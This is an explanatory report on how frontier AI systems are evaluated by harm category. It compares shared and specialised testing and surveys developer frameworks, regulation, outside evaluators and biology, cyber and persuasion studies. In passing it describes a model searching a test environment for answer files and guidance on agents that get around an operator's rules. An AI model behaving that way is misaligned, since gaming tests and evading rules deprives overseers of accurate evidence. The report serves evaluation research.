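# Harm-specific and shared infrastructure for evaluating AI systems

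## The parts of an AI evaluation, and which can be shared

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation more broadly, as measuring and anticipating how AI systems behave and affect society "to inform decisions about their use". For the most capable systems, the decision is usually whether to release a new model, and under what restrictions. Companies and governments base these decisions partly on evaluations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

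Most of this testing is organized by harm. One group of specialists tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, another tests whether it could help someone break into a computer network, and others test for persuasion or loss of human control. This division makes sense because virologists and hackers know different things, but a harm that belongs to no specialist may go untested. The usual proposals for catching such harms are shared tools, shared measurements and general monitoring. Nobody appears to have directly compared harm-by-harm testing with these shared approaches, so evidence of gaps doesn't show that the division caused them or that sharing would close them.

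### One release, tested harm by harm

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, divides an evaluation into three parts: defining objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. That scheme suits automated question sets. A hypothetical developer that plans to release a model in six weeks, and whose biology and cyber teams rarely talk, needs a longer one. Both teams have to work out which harms they are worried about before they choose a test, and somebody has to keep monitoring the model after release.

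Both teams begin with a threat model, which is an account of who or what would cause the harm, by what steps, and where the AI system would contribute. The biology team pictures a person with a general science education and no laboratory experience. The cyber team pictures a criminal group that already writes its own tools and wants to work faster. Neither threat model is much use to the other team. The British government's testing institute, UK AISI, concluded in its first year that evaluators cannot assess risk from their results without detailed threat modelling. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that this modelling often requires highly sensitive information about particular threat actors.

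The threat model also determines which property to test. A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. If a human attacker supplies the intent, capability and the strength of the safeguards matter most. If the worry is a model that acts against its operator's wishes, evaluators also need to test propensity, since a model might be able to copy itself to another server but never try. Even professionals use the term "capability evaluation" in different ways. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators use it when they want to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while businesses use it when they want to know whether a system can automate a task.

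Tasks depend on the harm too. The biology team writes questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, with help from virologists. The cyber team builds "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text in a target computer. Testers cannot safely ask a model to cause a mass-casualty event, so both teams use proxies, and each proxy needs an argument that it measures what it is meant to measure (evaluators call this construct validity). Specialists are also needed for different areas within each category of harm. UK AISI found that performance could vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area did not show that a model would be of little help in the others.

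A model's first answer may not show its full ability. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring that ability out. The methods are much the same for any harm: testers rewrite the prompt, give the model software, let it reason for longer, and get around its safeguards. The main precaution, also common to all harms, is to keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the reported scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI testing bodies, recommends three separate sets of test items. Testers explore with two to five items, tune their prompts on roughly 70–80% of the total, and leave the remaining 20–30% unused until the final run.

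Teams evaluating different harms can use the same techniques, but how hard they should push the model depends on the harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues for matching the effort to the sophistication of the assumed attacker, and for writing the match down in advance. On that view, the cyber team, which simulates experienced criminals, should push the model harder than a team that simulates an amateur.

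Running the tests is the easiest part of an evaluation to share, although the environments they run in often differ by subject. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines a sandbox as a controlled environment with mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and capturing evidence, none of which is specific to biology or cyber. NAAIMES advises testers in any subject to log full inputs and outputs, the model version, the provider and all relevant settings. The access that outside evaluators ask for also varies little. UK AISI wants a "helpful-only" version of the model alongside the one that the public will use, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. But a cyber agent needs dummy machines to attack, whereas the biology questions need little more than a chat window, and *Safactory* (2026) notes that existing sandbox systems often support only domain-specific environments.

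Only part of the grading can be shared across subjects. UK AISI uses a second language model to mark open answers against a rubric written by experts in the field, and calibrates the model's marks against those of human experts. The marking software can be used for any subject, but each subject needs its own rubric. It also needs its own calibration, because a model's agreement with virologists is no evidence that it would agree with security engineers.

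The developer then reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model. Both teams could use a common layout, though each will want to withhold different details. The release decision follows from a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which risks it tracks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, uses "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that approach half marks for justifying that its elicitation matches what real attackers would attempt, a criticism of the link between threat model and test. Thresholds differ by harm, but the developer makes one release decision for the whole model and cannot release the model's biology capabilities while holding back its cyber skills, except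 by blocking some requests.

Observation after release is the part of an evaluation with the least reason to be divided by type of harm, because people can report problems without knowing in advance what the harm will turn out to be. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares it with medicine, where some side effects are hard to anticipate before patients use a drug. Reports to a US database of vaccine reactions helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

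*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software test system with this split between fixed and changeable parts. The scenarios, the bank of knowledge questions, the set of harmful requests and the marking rubric change with the harm, while the scheduling, test environment, logging and scoring machinery stay the same. Jin and colleagues ran the full system on twelve commercial models for chemistry and biology, then ran a small cyber pilot on three, for which they had to adapt the shared part. In the chemical and biological tests, an automated attacker pressed each model for five rounds and adapted to its replies. In the cyber pilot, it followed a fixed script for three rounds, and the models had tools. Jin and colleagues claim that the procedure carries over from one harm to another, but they do not claim that the numerical scale does, so scores of 70 in biology and 70 in cyber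 need not mean equal danger.

### Four things that "shared" can mean

People use the word for at least four arrangements, and evidence for one of them often gets spent on another.

When teams share software and environments, they run different tests on common code, sandboxes and log formats. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework, is an example. Common software saves work and makes results easier for others to check, but people still have to think of the tests.

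When organisations and model access are shared, one institution tests for several harms, ideally under one agreement with the developer. According to NIST (2026), its AI centre runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and also assesses cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Such an institution can move staff between subjects and compare results across them. But working in the same institution doesn't guarantee that staff share information. UK AISI, for good security reasons, divides its staff into groups with different access and restricts sensitive material to those who need it.

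Shared measurement is more ambitious, because one score has to count as evidence about several harms. A developer might treat a jump in general reasoning as a warning about both biology and cyber. Tests for a specific harm already measure a good deal of general ability. In the chemical and biological question bank that Jin and colleagues used, only 304 of the 3,773 knowledge questions concern hazards specifically, and the rest cover prerequisite science. Safeguards are harder to measure with a shared score. In the same experiments, Claude Opus 4 scored 97.0 out of 100 for resisting dangerous requests in biology but 82.0 in chemistry, although its knowledge of chemistry was stronger. A shared measurement might therefore work for knowledge but mislead about safety.

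General monitoring means watching real use, system behaviour and incidents without deciding in advance which harms to look for. It is useful when nobody has listed the harms yet, but much of what it finds will already have happened to someone.

### The same release with shared parts

If the imagined developer had all four, both teams would work in one sandbox with one log format, an outside institute would test both subjects under a single access agreement, and everybody would see the results of a general-capability test in the first week.

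UK AISI's pilot scheme sorts tests into tiers. Light automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. Deeper manual work takes another one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, can take several weeks. With common tools, the developer can use the six weeks to run light tests on many subjects, then spend the remaining time wherever a result looks alarming. This only works if the light tests don't miss anything serious, which UK AISI treats as an open question.

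Teams also benefit from contact with each other. The cyber team has written software that lets the model plan and use tools. The biology team borrows it, and the same model scores higher. An analyst who reads both teams' logs notices that the model has been searching for answer files left in the test environment, which neither team's rubric covers. After the release, monitoring detects a rise in faked intimate images, which neither team had tested for.

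The threat models, tasks and rubrics stay as separate as before, but the shared sandbox gives the developer a new weakness. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance through a wrong setting, and that testers may struggle to see this in the overall scores. If that happens in the shared sandbox, both teams underestimate the model. Separate set-ups might have produced different results, which might have led someone to look for the cause.

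### Five kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is a harm, or a condition under which a harm arises, that no adequate evaluation addresses. Different kinds of gaps need different remedies. The pairings of gaps and remedies below are claims about what could work in principle, and the evidence may not support them.

1. A harm may have no category. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks and give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. General monitoring could bring a neglected harm to light. Somebody would then have to write a test for it, which hands the work back to specialists.

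2. A harm may fall between categories. Suppose an attacker uses a model to win the trust of a laboratory employee, then to get into the laboratory's computers, and finally to make sense of the biological data there. Specialists in persuasion, cyber and biology might each find their own step unremarkable. A shared organisation could close this gap if its staff designed scenarios that run across all three subjects, and shared environments would make those scenarios cheaper to build.

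3. A category may have no valid test. Misinformation has been on everyone's list for years, yet Weidinger and colleagues argue that measuring it takes at least three kinds of study: checks of factual accuracy, experiments on what people believe, and research on how false claims spread. Harm-specific work looks like the better remedy here, because the missing ingredient is knowledge of the subject. A shared measurement could stand in only if a general score turned out to predict the harm.

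4. A test may run under unrepresentative conditions. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, can distort results in another way, because the model may behave differently once it does. General monitoring could expose such mismatches, and pooled spending on realistic environments might shrink them. Testers would still need a threat model to know which conditions to imitate.

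5. No independent party may have run the test. The developer's result then stands unchecked, even if the test itself is excellent. Shared organisations and model access are the most direct remedy, since one agreement could open a model to outside testers for several harms. An agreement that covers only biology would close the gap for biology and leave it open everywhere else.

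## Who evaluates frontier AI systems, and by which harm categories

Developers choose most of the harms that AI systems are tested for, and they run most of the tests themselves. Government institutes and a few dozen outside organisations also test some "frontier" models (the most capable at the time), usually by agreement with the company that built them. Whether a harm is tested for therefore depends a good deal on a few lists that companies and lawmakers have drawn up separately.

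### The harms that developers track

A company's safety framework is the best public guide to what it tests before a release, since the company has to measure whatever it sets a threshold for. In 2025 the harm categories in four large developers' frameworks overlapped heavily. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) named three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the research that produces better models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) had the longest list, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) had one of the shortest.

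| Harm | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Under study | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Watched, without a threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models that evade human control | Under study | Only once a model can automate research | Yes, as an exploratory approach | No |
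| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | No | Added | No |

Two companies that both track cyberattack can set different thresholds for it. Meta asked whether a model would uniquely enable an attacker to carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. OpenAI set its lower threshold at a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm. A model could reach that threshold while attackers still had other options, so the same test results could put it over OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

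Companies have disagreed most about persuasion. OpenAI began tracking it in December 2023, alongside cyber, CBRN and model autonomy. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o as a borderline medium risk for persuasion and a low risk in the other three areas. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list, saying it would address the problem through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

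OpenAI also published its criteria for tracking a harm. The harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion seems to fit the last criterion poorly, because a campaign to change people's minds usually takes time and sometimes fails. Five months later, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had considered highly persuasive models in 2024 and decided that the capability was too poorly understood to make commitments about.

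These companies were looking at much the same technology, so their lists probably differ because they have different views about what counts as catastrophic and what they can measure. A company may still test for a harm after dropping it from its framework. OpenAI could go on measuring persuasion, for example, but a bad result would no longer trigger the framework's rules on release.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the non-profit SaferAI in December 2025, is the most detailed attempt to measure how hard companies look for harms that no one has listed. SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median for risk identification, the part most relevant to coverage gaps, was 16%. Most companies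 scored near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They concentrated on predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber, and did not define a process for detecting other risks.

The raters scored written commitments, which may not match practice, so a company with a low score may do more than it has promised. They also gave more weight to whether a commitment existed than to its quality. The standard set by aviation and nuclear power is demanding, since those industries had decades of accidents to learn from. Still, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 47% on risk identification, about three times the median.

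The same raters also found that companies can list a harm without describing mitigations for it. For loss of control, companies mostly described open research directions instead. Some companies had also weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification, and without a log of the changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. These lists and scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to its page on the policy, so its 34% score applies to an older version.

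### The harms that lawmakers name

The European Union has tried to combine a fixed list of harms with a duty to look for others. Its AI Act sorts most AI systems into risk tiers by intended use, which works badly for a general-purpose model that people can use for almost anything. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recount in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that lawmakers added separate rules for such models late in the negotiations. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, which are roughly risks of harm on the scale of a whole society.

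The Code has two tracks. Under the fixed track, a company that signs must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must assess all four even if its own framework omits one. Under the open track, it must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The company considers what its model can do, what it tends to do and how people will use it, along with what is known about incidents and similar models. It then decides which of these risks are systemic and must analyse those as well.

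OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, but a few months later it signed the Code, which requires it to assess manipulation in Europe anyway. Meta refused to sign the Code and must still comply with the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

The open track could matter more for coverage gaps, but it is also easier to satisfy on paper, because the company conducts the search and makes the first judgement about what counts as systemic. If a company searches briefly and finds nothing new, a regulator can challenge that result only by doing some searching itself. The Code calls for the kind of work that the twelve companies in SaferAI's rating had promised least about.

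Manipulation is one of the four risks named in the Code, but naming it didn't give regulators a way to measure it. Founders Pledge, a charitable funder, gave the research group Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force on manipulation evaluations for the EU's AI Office. The task force was to supply metrics that the Office needed before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Founders Pledge also funded manipulation evaluations by FAR.AI, another research organisation, for the Office's consortium on manipulation. A funder has reasons to stress the need for its grants, but it's still striking that philanthropists were paying for these tests about a year after the Code appeared. Gardhouse and colleagues worry more broadly that enforcing the Act takes technical expertise and money that governments struggle to supply.

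American states have mostly attached legal duties to the companies' own documents. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, including for models they use only internally. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks by poorly supervised AI and models that evade their developer's control, but not manipulation. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although the SaferAI raters point out that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation. The penalty may encourage companies to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

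Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). This gives outsiders a legal role, but an auditor who checks whether a company kept its promises has little reason to ask about a harm the company never mentioned.

### How governments divide the work

The British and American testing institutes both organise much of their work around named harms. In late 2024, after its first year of testing, UK AISI described its areas as misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The safeguards work examines protections against many kinds of attack, so it applies across the harm categories. Societal impacts is also broad, and includes whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe.

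The institute said it chose these areas because they had the greatest potential for harm, because government had special expertise in some of them, notably national security, and because it didn't want to repeat others' work. Within a year it had expanded the list, when the societal impacts team took on criminal misuse and social destabilisation. So an institute that divides its work by harm can start evaluating new harms fairly quickly, provided that somebody notices them and there is money for staff.

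Some of its methods are less tied to the list. In what it calls goal-based probing, an expert gives the model a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and sees how far it gets. The expert might come across a harm that nobody had planned for. But UK AISI says that expert probing takes a lot of human effort and that testers usually try each scenario only once, so they could easily miss something that happens in one conversation out of fifty.

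The choice of models can also leave gaps. UK AISI concentrated on systems it expected to match or beat the best general-purpose models, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. For example, a small model trained on biological data might matter a great deal to the biology team but not meet this criterion.

Ministers can also change the list of harms. When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a criminal misuse team to be run jointly with the Home Office. The government would have had to decide which harms the state should worry about however the institute arranged its teams.

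The American counterpart, part of NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tests cover several harms as well as general skills. According to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* of November 2026, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It had no permanent director then and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this will politicise the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

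CAISSI's recent work shows both ways of organising evaluation. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, the first test from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts curated the questions and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Writing the test required chemists, and its results are little evidence about any other field.

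In the same month CAISSI published guidance that isn't tied to any field. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the centre wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The ten voluntary practices cover AI agents that get around an operator's rules during training or testing, whether they were solving chemistry problems or attacking a dummy network. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down bad behaviour, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and telling the government.

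The most formal American testing scheme covers only one harm category, cyber capabilities. President Trump established it in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the procedure. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber skills, and a model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before they first release it to "trusted partners", which include companies running critical infrastructure.

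The order gives no public definition of a covered model, and the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can catch mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessing. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since attackers could learn from a published cyber test what the government considers dangerous, and developers could train on it. But that doesn't explain why the same official should write the standard and apply it.

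The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms that the tests measure offensive cyber capabilities and that companies can decline to take part. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a start date. The government still hadn't released the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

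A model that was alarmingly capable in biology but mediocre at hacking would apparently not become a covered model under this scheme. CAISI could still test it if the developer agreed, but with $10 million a year and no permanent director, the agency is a weak safeguard.

### Outside evaluators and their specialities

Many independent evaluators specialise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of private organisations, "often with focuses on particular risks", and names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. SecureBio tests biological capabilities, and Irregular works on cyber risks. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their operators or pursue their own goals. FAR.AI and Apart Research work on manipulation, so each of the EU's four specified risks has at least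 one specialist, although governments mostly handle nuclear and radiological weapons.

Fewer organisations in this group are clearly responsible for evaluating harms outside those four. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that external assessments typically cover technical functions, performance or a specific field, such as bias or CBRN, and that there is little consensus on what they should cover. Academics and civil society groups do much of the work on bias, privacy and labour, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* describes a "stark division of labor" between them and the developers.

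People also disagree about the role of outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about critical capabilities and mitigations, "in appropriate contexts". In that role, an outsider checks only for the harms the developer has listed. UK AISI wants outsiders to have a broader role, and counts freedom from conflicts of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" among the advantages of independence. Evaluators need that freedom to do much about harms that don't fit an existing category.

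Outside evaluators have little bargaining power, even in biology, one of the best-established harm categories. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes SecureBio's 2026 test of OpenAI's Astra model. The two organisations had agreed on five business days, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days.

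Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that testers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap that they reach before they can finish a large evaluation. This kind of shared infrastructure makes testing worse because each additional group leaves less capacity for the others. A common access agreement would help only if the developer also supplied more capacity.

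Other costs are specific to one harm. The chief executive of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber test, built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. He would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about those flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and better shared software wouldn't lower that price.

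Outside evaluators also tend to see models late and with limited access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. This matters most for loss of control. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a smart model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal testing, before any outsider is invited to test it. For the risk that a customer builds a biological weapon, a test just before release is early enough, at least in principle. Loss of control is already on the list of harm categories, so adding a new category wouldn't solve the problem Hobbhahn describes.

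Few evaluators are fully independent of the companies they assess. METR said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, apart from free use of their products. It also said that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company employees. Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic chose in September 2026 for a team of embedded evaluators, also has a business promoting the use of Anthropic's products, but the press releases about the arrangement didn't mention a conflict of interest.

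Most of this evaluation depends on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator may therefore hesitate to propose testing for a harm that the company would rather not discuss, although such self-censorship would leave no public trace.

### Who ran the 519 evaluations in 75 system cards

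The best figures on who tests frontier AI systems come from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 for everyone else, or just over two per card. Developers tend to use the same outside evaluators, some of which receive money from developers whose systems they help evaluate.

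Most tests are internal, as one would expect, because developers have the model months before anyone else and need results while there is still time to change it. The same outside organisations test models from several companies, which allows them to compare the models. But when one of these evaluators overlooks something, it may overlook it at several companies.

Money for outside evaluation comes mainly from the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. In the mapping, funding is significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. That suggests another explanation for coverage gaps, which has little to do with how evaluators organise their tests. If a few funders care most about biological weapons and loss of control, evaluators will hire for those subjects, and other harms may be neglected because nobody will pay to evaluate them. Shared software wouldn't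 change that, but a new funder with different interests might, even if every team kept working separately.

The mapping's headline figures can't be used to test that idea because they divide evaluations by evaluator and funder, not by harm. A breakdown by harm would show whether, for instance, outsiders run half of the biology tests and almost none of the manipulation tests, or whether the 68% figure holds roughly across all harms. A count also gives a question set that runs overnight the same weight as a month of expert red-teaming, so the outsiders' share of the effort could be larger or smaller than their share of the tests.

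System cards contain only what a company decided to publish. The mapping has a similar acknowledged limit, since its network shows only what evaluators and funders disclose. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now", and cards often give few details about how a test produced its result. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, but Founders Pledge complains that results are scattered across system cards, papers and leaderboards. Results from classified government tests may never appear in any of these places.

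Coverage gaps are hard to count from public documents. When a system card contains no result for manipulation, the company may have skipped the test, run it and kept the result private, or left it to an outside group that published elsewhere. For biological weapons, the company may also have withheld the details because they would help someone build a weapon.

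## The case for testing each harm separately

Developers test models in order to make decisions, many of which concern a single harm. In 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use CBRN weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4, it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it switched on stricter protections as a precaution, as Ho and Berg recount in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). To determine whether the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to find out how much further an amateur gets with the model than without it. It couldn't have learned that from a high score for hacking or general reasoning.

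The case for testing each harm separately starts with the different obstacles an attacker faces. Making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, while crippling a company with a cyberattack requires getting through its network. Each field has its own experts who know where people usually fail, and they keep different information secret and need different amounts of evidence before they believe a result. When UK AISI compared models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, it warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

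### Novices in a biology laboratory

The usual worry in biology is that a model will make up for a person's lack of training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with people working in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

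The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference on this outcome.

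Other results looked better for the models. Of the participants who had a model, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who did not, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with a model also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty was 0.74 to 2.62, so a model might have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

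Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. The models gave decent step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. It would have been hard to learn any of this from a written test, which can't show whether a beginner notices a bad answer or keeps a culture sterile.

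The trial had less statistical power than its designers intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The designers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. It does show that models can do very well on written biology tests while giving novices only modest practical help.

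### Models attacking simulated networks

A cyberattack can happen entirely on computers, so UK AISI can test a model by letting it carry one out. The institute first adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Ghanem's team turned to "cyber ranges", simulated networks that it designed around the risks it wanted to understand.

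One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and setting off alerts carries no penalty.

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the chain. It averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A month later UK AISI reported that a newer version did better and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

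UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder cyber range the institute had built, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but both Astra models solved it in every run that finished. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts.

| Reported | Range | Model | Runs solved |
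|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
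| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

To solve Zero Energy, a model had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI hadn't seen on earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

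The caveats are substantial. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and one important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. The institute nevertheless considers the results a conservative estimate of what these models can do. That can be true even if real companies are harder to attack than the simulation. Weighing the caveats against the institute's view takes someone who knows what a security team would have noticed and how much the router mistake helped the models.

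### Debate champions and charity canvassers

Persuasion is hard to test without people to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. Some participants instead chatted with an AI about something non-political, to show how much ratings would change without an attempt to persuade.

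The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the non-political chat did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

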